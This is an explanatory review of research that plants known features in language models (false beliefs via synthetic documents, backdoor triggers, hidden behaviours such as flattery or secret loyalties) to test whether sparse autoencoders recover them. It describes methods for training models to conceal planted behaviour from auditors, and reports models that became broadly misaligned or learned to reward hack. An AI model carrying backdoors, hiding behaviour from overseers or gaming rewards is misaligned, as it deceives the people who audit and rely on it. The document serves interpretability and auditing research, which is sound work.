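# Planting known features in pretrained language models to test dictionary learning

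## Why plant a feature in a language model?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers at each layer and uses them to predict the next word. Dictionary learning is a family of methods for splitting those numbers into parts that a person can name, such as one for French text and another for the names of cities. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on those numbers. Researchers have trained SAEs on models as small as GPT-2 Small and as large as GPT-4. But nobody has a list of the parts a language model actually uses, so researchers have nothing to check an SAE's results against. Planting gives them one known part to check. An experimenter puts something into the model, such as a secret word, a false belief or a hidden trigger, and then tests whether the SAE finds it.

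### Activations, features and superposition

The numbers inside the model are its activations. A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer reads this running vector and adds its own output to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, write it as a plain sum:

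$$x^{(l)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{l} \text{Layer}_{j-1}\big(x^{(j-1)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the vector for the token and its position before the first layer, and $x^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that is used very often in this literature, has 26 layers, and its residual stream vectors have 2,304 entries.

Looking at the model one neuron at a time does not get far, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual working assumption is that the meaningful units are directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the standard statement of this "linear representation hypothesis": a model represents each concept as a direction, and the directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. A feature, in this sense, is a property that the model itself represents, and it shows up as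 some amount of that direction in the activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, spell out a stronger version, on which every activation at a given place in the model is roughly a sum of a few vectors from one large shared dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

The $f_j$ are the feature directions. The amounts $a_j$ are never negative, and for any one token almost all of them are zero.

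The number of features $m$ can be far larger than the number of dimensions. Exactly perpendicular directions run out quickly (2,304 dimensions have room for 2,304 of them), but there are vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks. When features were active often, the network gave the most important ones a dimension each and left out the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them than it had dimensions, at the price of some interference. This is superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as compression, which seems the right way to think of it. Cross-talk between two features costs something only when both are active at once, so rare features are cheap to pack together, while common or important ones tend to get cleaner directions. (Planted features are often rare on purpose.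 A secret trigger that appeared in every other sentence would not be much of a secret.)

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, stressed that it needs only unlabelled activations: nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$:

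$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry $z_j$ is the value of one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary. The column $d_j$ is its decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss small:

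$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes having many latents active at once. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and enforces sparsity by keeping the $k$ largest latents for each activation and setting the others to zero. Dictionaries have many more latents than the activations have dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, which is 32 for each dimension of the residual stream.

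Nothing in the loss refers to the model's features. The hope is that the decoder vectors $d_j$ end up parallel to the feature directions $f_j$, and an example with two dimensions and three features is enough to see both why they might and why they might not. Put the features 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose the SAE has the best possible three-latent dictionary. Its decoder vectors are exactly these three, its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of them, and all biases are zero. If feature 1 is active with strength 2, then $x = (2, 0)$ and the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the negative values, which are pure cross-talk, and leaves $z = (2, 0, 0)$. The reconstruction is perfect, even though two dimensions carry three features.

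When features 1 and 2 are active together with strengths 2 and 1, $x = (1.5,\ 0.87)$, the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the SAE returns $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$. It misses feature 2, even though that feature's decoder vector is exactly right, and the squared error is 0.75. If this pair rarely occurs, the error adds little to the loss.

But suppose the pair is common. Add a fourth latent with decoder vector $(0.87,\ 0.5)$, which points along the sum of the two features, and let a top-1 rule keep only the largest latent. On the mixed activation, the new latent has value 1.73, which exceeds latent 1, and $1.73 \times (0.87,\ 0.5)$ gives back $(1.5,\ 0.87)$ exactly. On activations with a single feature, the old latents still win. The error is now zero in every case so far, with one active latent each time, but the fourth latent corresponds to no feature of the model. The $\lambda$ penalty would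 not have prevented this, because the latents sum to 3 in the true description of the mixed activation and only 1.73 in the false one. If feature 1 stood for legal text and feature 2 for French, a person who looked at the passages that activate the fourth latent would label it "French legal text" and see nothing wrong.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, lists this merging of independent units among the known problems with sparsity as a goal. It also describes an extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per activation could in theory reconstruct every activation without explaining anything.

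### Good scores without the right features

Researchers usually defend an SAE with two kinds of evidence. One is how well it reconstructs the activations, often measured by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that $\hat{x}$ reproduces. The other is how readable its latents are. In the automated scoring that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model writes a description of a latent from passages that activate it. A language model judge then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. A high score means that the description fits the latent, but it doesn't establish that the language model under study computes anything with that latent.

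In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters. In many settings, the readability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. One plausible reason is that a random network's activations still carry information about which word it received, so a latent can fire on a particular word and be easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a latent is.

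Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They froze either its decoder vectors or its encoder at random values, or let the decoder vectors move only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. These baselines scored 0.87 on readability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on whether a few latents suffice to detect a labelled concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's knowledge. However, the "soft-frozen" version with the 0.8 limit can still learn a lot. A vector with cosine 0.8 to its starting point can have cosine 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This objection does not apply to the result of Heap and colleagues, whose language models had no learned features to find.

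The scores also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the ones in SAEBench and found that two of them, at some settings, got worse the longer an SAE trained. The underlying reason, he writes, is that the true features of a language model are unknown, so the field ranks its SAEs by proxies. Better proxies would help, but they wouldn't settle which claim a good score supports. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, uses sentiment as its example. A unit may predict the sentiment of a text, let an experimenter change the sentiment of the output, or carry the model's own decision about sentiment, and each of these claims needs its own test.

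### Substitutes for the missing list

The most obvious way to test dictionary learning against known features is to generate artificial activations from them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, building in correlations and hierarchies ("golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is), and train SAEs on the result. They describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, since an SAE design that fails when activations are sums of directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Some designs do fail. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on their own synthetic data, three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Success would be harder to interpret, because it carries over to a real model only to the extent that real activations share the structure the benchmark's designers gave the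 artificial ones.

Makelov and colleagues kept a real model and chose a task whose concepts seemed clear already. GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe every such prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the two appear. For each value $v$ of an attribute $a$, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average:

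$$u_{a=v} = \text{mean}(x \mid a=v) - \text{mean}(x)$$

These vectors make up a supervised dictionary, so called because the labels come from people. It allows very precise edits. To change one name into another, the researchers subtracted one vector and added another. More than 80% of the time, the model's prediction then matched the one it made when they swapped in activations from a prompt that really had the other name. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents before there was a clear effect. Unlike the standard scores, the test also distinguished trained SAEs from one with a frozen random decoder, but only if they were trained on the task's own prompts. Those trained on web text did about as well as the frozen one.

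Their choice of attributes relied on an earlier study that had mapped how GPT-2 Small does this task. Venhoff and colleagues designed SAGE to remove that dependence. For each attribute, SAGE takes pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute and estimates which connections between the model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) matter most to the answer. It then builds the supervised dictionary at those places from 10,000 prompts. Reconstructions from the dictionary scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity on the name task in GPT-2 Small, and above 0.9 on a pattern-copying task in Pythia 70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs did worse than the supervised dictionaries in all three models. In Gemma-2-2B, for the edit with the largest effect on the output, changing 16 latents gave the right answer in 40 to 50% of cases.

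A supervised dictionary shows that certain human concepts are enough to rebuild and edit the activations on one task. It doesn't show that the model's own units are those concepts, and Makelov and colleagues concede that quite different sets of attributes might fit as well. Venhoff and colleagues therefore call their features *approximate* ground truth. The approach also needs someone to write down the attributes in advance and produce thousands of labelled prompts, which suits names and word order but not a hidden objective.

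### Planting as a test

Planting uses a real model, as the supervised approach does, but the experimenter sets the ground truth, which is the main advantage of synthetic data. A test has four steps.

1. Plant. The experimenter trains the model further on examples or documents that carry the chosen content, or adds a chosen vector to its activations on chosen tokens.
2. Verify. The experimenter checks that the plant took hold. If a model never learned its secret word, there is nothing for an SAE to find, and a reader of the results would hold the failure against the wrong network.
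3. Search. A person or an AI agent applies the method under test without knowing the answer. The method may be an SAE, or a relative such as a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once.
4. Score. The experimenter compares what the search turned up with what went in. The comparison can be geometric (the cosine between a decoder vector and the added vector) or practical (did the investigator name the secret word?).

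Statisticians have worked this way for decades. *Evaluating Statistical Methods Using Plasmode Data Sets* (Gadbury, Xiang and colleagues, 2008) defines a plasmode as a data set that comes from real data but about which the analyst knows part of the truth. In the simplest kind, made in the laboratory, biologists add a known quantity of particular RNA molecules to a real sample and check whether a statistical method detects them. Gadbury and colleagues did the equivalent on a computer. They took gene measurements from eight control rats and split them at random into two groups of four. The groups did not differ in treatment, so any gene that a method flagged was a false positive. They then added effects of realistic size to a known share of the genes, between 5 and 20%, and checked the results of 15 statistical methods against the truth.

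Outside interpretability, such studies have begun to use language models. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested whether audits can detect interactions, where a model treats a combination of identities differently than the summed effects of each identity would predict. They removed every interaction from models' real answers about invented people, then planted new ones of known size. Their own method recovered 84% of the planted interactions, while the customary criterion recovered 32%.

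Schreck, Slynko and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* that fully simulated data can cover any scenario, including extreme ones, but its realism depends on how well the analyst understands the process being imitated. Plasmodes keep the structure of real data, including its dependencies, but are tied to the sample at hand. Planting has the same strengths and the same limit, and while it can show that a method missed a feature, it can't easily show that a method invented one. In the rat data, the random split guaranteed that no gene differed except those Gadbury and colleagues had altered, so they could count false alarms as well as misses. In a language model, only the planted features are known, so a latent that matches none of them may be an artefact like "French legal text" above or a real feature that the model learned by itself.

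Makelov and colleagues had a more basic worry that toy models might leave out something crucial about real ones, and they thought similar objections applied to features injected by hand into a real model. The strength of this objection depends on how the feature is planted. When the experimenter adds a vector to the activations, its direction is known exactly, but no part of the model has learned to produce it. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce a feature and act on it, but the experimenter can't specify the feature's direction in advance.

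## How is a feature planted, and how sure can we be that it is there?

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen texts, can change every weight in the model, but experimenters often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. An adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction to it from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64, in which $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, holds about one million. The experimenter can also remove the adapter to compare the modified model with the original.

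### Example conversations

The most direct way to plant a feature is to train the model on examples of the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* for 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. They prompted a version of Claude Sonnet without the usual refusals to play PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant with the chosen behaviour, and collected 3,000 conversations that clearly showed it. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would behave normally the rest of the time. Then they trained a rank-64 adapter on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for one pass through the data. They computed the loss only on the assistant's messages, so the model learned to give such replies but not to write the users' questions.

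To check that each behaviour had been planted, they generated 50 scenarios for it, had a language model score every reply from 0 to 10, and measured the share of replies that scored 5 or more. They also measured this share for the untouched Llama model, because an ordinary chat model may already show some behaviours, such as flattery. Every trained model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untouched one.

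This check can still overstate how well a feature was planted if the new prompts resemble the training data. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the training topics, although the training did change their results on a separate test for gender bias.

### Synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning plants a claim without demonstrating any behaviour. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant false claims, for example that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They started from a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. The consequences settle questions that the bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year would still be as long if gravity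 followed an inverse cube law. A language model then listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generated ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them after a critique. The researchers trained an adapter on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts, with the same next-word objective as in pretraining.

Each document began with a tag that did not count towards the loss. Without the tag and the web texts, the model tended to mention the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that mixing in unrelated text also weakens the traces that narrow training leaves in the activations.

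Training on documents can plant behaviours too. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the chosen behaviour. After training on these, Llama showed the behaviour when prompted to act as PRISM-4. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored but contained no examples of it. The model then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents. They describe the work as preliminary.

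A planted belief is harder to verify than flattery, because a model can repeat a sentence without using it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain the safety rules of a bakery kitchen, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, tasks in which the planted claim mattered only indirectly. They also challenged the claim directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Most planted claims survived, except the least plausible ones.

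The gravity claim gave a mixed result. The model used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that asserted the law, it correctly identified the law as the error. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some earlier results with synthetic documents, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs. On that view, there is no single answer to whether the planting succeeded, and an experiment should report which tendencies it checked.

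The untouched model is again an important control. Its answers already matched many false claims about events after its training data ended, because those claims were plausible. A high score on such a claim after training is therefore only weak evidence that the documents had an effect.

### A trigger and its response

To plant a backdoor, the experimenter needs two sets of examples. In the first, the prompt contains the trigger, such as an unusual string of characters, and the reply shows the planted behaviour. In the second, similar prompts without the trigger get ordinary replies. The second set is needed because a model trained only on the first could fit it by showing the behaviour whether or not the trigger is present. The training is the same as for example conversations, using an adapter or updating all the weights.

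Verifying a planted feature requires measuring how often the behaviour occurs with and without the trigger, in both the fine-tuned model and the original. The rate should be high only in the fine-tuned model with the trigger. It also helps to test near misses, such as the trigger with one character changed, because a model trained on one odd string may have learned to respond to odd strings in general. In that case, an SAE latent for odd strings would correctly reflect what the model learned but would look like an error.

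Some plants are conditional even when they aren't described as backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues test their models with a standing instruction that the model is PRISM-4, without naming the behaviour. An SAE applied to activations from prompts without that instruction might pick up much less of the plant.

### Training against confession

Many fine-tuned models will describe their planted behaviour when asked. This is decent evidence that the planting worked, but it makes the behaviour too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training.

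They first built an automated pipeline to extract confessions, using hostile questions and prefills (opening words that the tester puts into the model's reply). One language model picked out the conversations that contained confessions, and another rewrote the replies so that they revealed nothing. In the simpler version of the second stage, they trained the model on the rewritten conversations together with examples of the behaviour, so that it would learn to hide the behaviour without losing it. The other version used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from good and bad examples, with the original confessions as the bad ones. In both versions, they froze the first adapter, trained a new one, and added the two together.

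On 50 held-out prompts and prefills, both versions greatly reduced confessions, and KTO reduced them more. Models trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on conversations. All of the models still showed their planted behaviour more than unmodified Llama did, so the second stage had not erased it.

Training the model to conceal the behaviour complicates the ground truth, because the finished model then differs from the original in two trained respects, the behaviour and the concealment. A method that compares the two models could find the concealment and miss the behaviour.

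### A known behaviour without a known direction

None of the checks so far involves a direction in the activations, and neither does the training. Fine-tuning on text minimizes a loss of this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so any two sets of weights that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, even if their activations differ.

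Different changes to the activation can produce the same behaviour, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the later layers compute a score $w \cdot x$ with $w = (1, 1)$, and the model gives the planted reply if training raises that score by 2. Training could add $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ or $(1, 1)$ to the activation, since each raises the score by 2. If the model already had a feature along $(1, 0)$, such as sarcasm, adding $(2, 0)$ uses that feature more. If it had no feature along $(0, 1)$, adding $(0, 2)$ creates a new feature direction. Adding $(1, 1)$ uses both directions. The behaviour is identical in all three cases, but $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ are perpendicular, so a decoder vector that matched one perfectly would have cosine similarity zero with the other.

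In practice, which of these options training produces depends on the model's history, because gradient descent takes the changes that reduce the loss fastest from where the model starts. Anthropic researchers found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the specification of intended behaviour used in an earlier training stage.

### Persona features in emergent misalignment

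In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples in one narrow field starts to behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The answers were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong, depending on the data set. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

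To find what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and kept fixed. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, adding its decoder vector at every token, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

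The strongest of the ten activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Nobody had put a toxic character into the car advice, but Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of speaker in pretraining, and that strengthening a malicious one lowers the loss by making wrong advice more likely, but also brings out that speaker's other traits. Their reinforcement learning experiments fit this explanation. The model received only a score for each answer, with no bad answers to copy, and still became broadly misaligned, as one would expect if the training had drawn on something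 already present.

This is only partly a case of a model using an existing feature more. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also had more activity in latents for sarcasm, while those trained on subtly wrong advice had more in a latent for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, even though the training data contained wrong answers. The latent accounts for much of the side effect, but the trained behaviour, giving wrong answers, must depend at least partly on something else.

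The behaviour also did not match the latent's activity in other experiments. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Some models trained on human-written answers scored as misaligned but showed little activity in this latent. Those models were often incoherent too, and Wang and colleagues think a different effect was probably responsible. An experimenter who relied on the misalignment score would have missed the change in the first case and might have looked for the wrong feature in the second.

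An adapter of rank 1 might seem to solve the problem. In that case $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so the correction to the layer's output is

$$BAx = (a \cdot x)\, b$$

which always points along $b$. As Wang and colleagues recount, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with adapters as small as this, on one weight matrix. The experimenter can then read $b$ off after training. But $b$ is only what the adapter adds at one place. Later layers respond to it, and an SAE further up may receive mostly their response, which could well be the old persona feature.

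### Steering the untouched model

If a direction found in the fine-tuned model also produces the behaviour in the original model, the original's later layers must already have been able to turn that direction into the behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) tested this for several kinds of planted feature by adding the vectors of latents from a modified crosscoder to the original models. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly said no, but it said yes once the cake latent's vector was added. A latent from the emergent misalignment models likewise made the originals misaligned.

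Other planted features transferred less well. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Steering the original model with the latent from that model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but produced no clear preference for cats. In a model trained to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it, two latents stood out. One led to caution and refusals and the other to riddles, but neither made the model say the word. The misalignment models also had a second latent, which controlled refusals. A single planted feature can evidently involve more than one direction, and some of what the model learned in training may be in the changed weights, which adding a vector to the original model cannot reproduce.

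Even a successful transfer doesn't establish that the direction was a feature of the original model. The cake vector could combine concepts that the original model represented but never used together, such as cakes, high temperatures and agreement. The transfer could still work because the original model's later layers would respond to each concept. The evidence is stronger for the toxic persona, because Wang and colleagues also showed that the latent activates on passages of ordinary text that fit the persona.

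The clearest example of a mixed result comes from mathematics. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward for correct answers in a required format. The latents that grew most dealt with formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding their directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, against 17.5% after the real training. Counting correct answers in any format, the rise was much smaller, from 27.5% to 33.3%. (The abstract puts the recovered share of the gain at about 80%. The confidence intervals are wide enough for that.)

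Du and colleagues then isolated a set of latents involved in arithmetic. Removing their contribution from the trained model cut its accuracy on school-level word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, so its full accuracy depends on them. But holding the same latents at a set level in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from training. During a long answer, the latents stay active in the trained model but fade in the original. A constant vector reproduces the formatting well enough, but it seems to work poorly for arithmetic, where the computation has to respond to each step.

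### Probes, patching and repeated plants

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses one direction to separate two labelled sets of activations. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell ordinary true statements from false ones in the edited model, then applied them to the planted claims. A planted claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false. Most claims planted with documents passed. However, most claims that the researchers had only put into a system prompt also passed, and models with such prompts often abandoned the claim when challenged. The test therefore can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary instruction.

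Their second test was more demanding. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics about which they planted nothing. Probes trained on 59 of the 60 topics had to classify the one left out. The planted truths prevented a probe from succeeding just by recognizing material from synthetic documents. The probes still picked out most of the false claims. They missed the most plausible ones: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before.

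Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model "knows" the other claims are false. They used an SAE to interpret one of these probes and found latents for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than web text does, so the probe may have picked up their tone. If so, an experimenter who used the probe's direction as the ground truth in a planting test would be scoring SAEs on how well they detect that tone.

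Activation patching gets closer to what the model uses. The experimenter runs the fine-tuned and the original model on the same prompt, copies the activation at one layer and token from the fine-tuned model into the original, and checks whether the planted behaviour follows. If it does, a narrower version tests a candidate direction $d$ of length 1 by copying only the part of the difference that lies along it:

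$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{orig}} + \big(d \cdot (x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{orig}})\big)\, d$$

If the full copy produces the behaviour and this one does not, $d$ is at most part of the plant. The choice of layer matters because a full copy just before the output will nearly always succeed. The activation there already determines the next token, so success does not show how the model arrived at it.

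Probing and patching both examine a single trained model. To learn whether a direction comes from the planted feature or from the particular training run, the experimenter has to plant the same feature several times with different random seeds, which vary details such as the order of the examples and the adapter's starting values. If the resulting directions nearly coincide, they can serve as ground truth for testing the SAE. If they differ but each one works, a low cosine similarity between a decoder vector and any one of them is weak evidence that the SAE failed.

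Wang and colleagues trained three seeds per data set to measure misalignment, but only one per data set to compare sarcasm latents with absurd answers. Du and colleagues compared training algorithms rather than seeds. The changes in latent activity had a mean correlation of 0.42 between algorithms. For one pair of algorithms, the overlap was 0.28 between the sets of most strengthened latents and 0.61 between the sets of most weakened ones, where 1 means identical sets. This suggests that the direction of a plant is neither arbitrary nor fixed by the task, though results probably vary more between algorithms than they would between seeds.

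### Frozen and retrained SAEs

An SAE trained before the planting can only describe activations with the decoder vectors it already has. Suppose fine-tuning creates a new feature with direction $v$, and the closest decoder vector has a cosine of 0.5 with it. That latent alone can account for at most a quarter of the squared length of the new part, leaving three quarters as reconstruction error, and its label describes a neighbouring concept. If no decoder vector is close to $v$, there may be no latent that responds. The reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model is therefore worth checking before anyone concludes that a planted feature is absent.

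The persona result is limited because Wang and colleagues used a frozen SAE, which could show old features becoming stronger but had no latent for a new one. They expected the frozen SAE to work because the fine-tuning was brief, and they suggest that longer training might need other tools. The results of Kassem and colleagues help address this limit, because they trained their dictionary on fine-tuned activations and still found a direction that made the original model misaligned. Studies collected in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also indicate that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has.

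Retraining the SAE can give a new feature its own latent, but it makes comparison harder. Separately trained SAEs number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 500 in one has no connection with latent 500 in the other. One solution is to continue training the old SAE on the new activations or data and see which latents change most, a method Wang and colleagues attribute to Bricken and colleagues. Du and colleagues instead trained one SAE on activations pooled from the original model and all its later checkpoints, so that each latent has the same direction across all of them. However, their SAE left about 52% of the variance unexplained even on the original model, so it could easily miss a new feature. They also announce a synthetic benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but report no results from it.

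A retrained SAE can still miss a rare plant. A latent for a trigger that hardly ever occurs in the SAE's training text reduces the total error very little, so the SAE will usually use that latent for a common feature instead. Kassem and colleagues attribute the failures of ordinary crosscoders on narrow plants to the same competition between features. An experimenter can avoid the problem by adding texts that contain the trigger, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which texts to add.

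## What counts as recovering a planted feature?

After planting a feature and training an SAE on the model, an experimenter can test for recovery in four ways. The first three tests are whether a decoder vector points in the planted direction, whether a latent fires when the plant is present and not otherwise, and whether changing that latent changes the planted behaviour. The fourth is whether an auditor, a person or AI agent who hasn't been told what was planted, can name the plant after looking at the latents. A latent can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

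| Test | What the experimenter must know | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The planted direction | The matching latent may never fire |
| Precision, recall and F1 | Which inputs contain the plant | The latent may have no effect on the behaviour |
| Steering and ablation | How to measure the behaviour | Other latents may do the same job |
| Naming by an auditor | The right answer and how to grade near misses | A good latent may go unread |

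### Cosine similarity

When the experimenter has added a known vector $v$ to the activations, the simplest score is the cosine similarity between $v$ and the nearest decoder vector:

$$\text{recovery}(v) = \max_j \frac{v \cdot d_j}{\|v\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Korznikov and colleagues count a feature in their synthetic data as recovered if it scores above 0.8, while Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, uses a threshold of 0.90. Both thresholds are conventions. A latent that scores 0.8 can account for at most 64% of the planted vector's squared length on its own, and one that scores 0.9 can account for at most 81%.

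When several features are planted, one latent's decoder vector can be the nearest to more than one of them. Chanin therefore pairs features with latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and reports the average similarity. Bal keeps the shared matches because they indicate a fault in the dictionary. In a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, one latent was the nearest match for 8 of 83 test concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

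A feature planted by fine-tuning has no known $v$, so the experimenter has to estimate it, for example by subtracting the average activation on prompts without the feature from the average on prompts with it. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.7 with the direction the model uses, a latent that perfectly matches that direction will score only 0.7.

Even a latent that matches a feature perfectly may not fire when the feature is present, because firing depends on the encoder. Bal trained a small network to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. A good SAE matched all 22 at the 0.90 threshold. But for two of them, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, the matched latent did not fire on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature. In both cases, the network represented two features with opposite directions, $f$ and $-f$, and the SAE had a single latent for the pair,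 with decoder vector $f$. When the feature with direction $-f$ is active, the latent's input is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero.

Bal had ignored the sign of the cosine, which is common practice, so the latent counted as a match for both features. Keeping the sign would have exposed the problem, and someone who plants a vector knows its sign. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of the 18 features above the bar had a silent match for the same reason. (The abstract puts the share of silent matches at up to 77%. That figure comes from an earlier run and covers 17 of all 22 nearest matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above the bar.)

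An experimenter who injects a vector also knows how much of it went in at each token, which allows a stricter score. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, derives it to compare SAEs trained on image models, but it works equally well for a plant. Suppose the experimenter adds $p_t v$ at token $t$ and the latent contributes $z_t d$, where $v$ and $d$ have length 1. The relative error is

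$$\frac{\sum_t \|z_t d - p_t v\|^2}{\sum_t p_t^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

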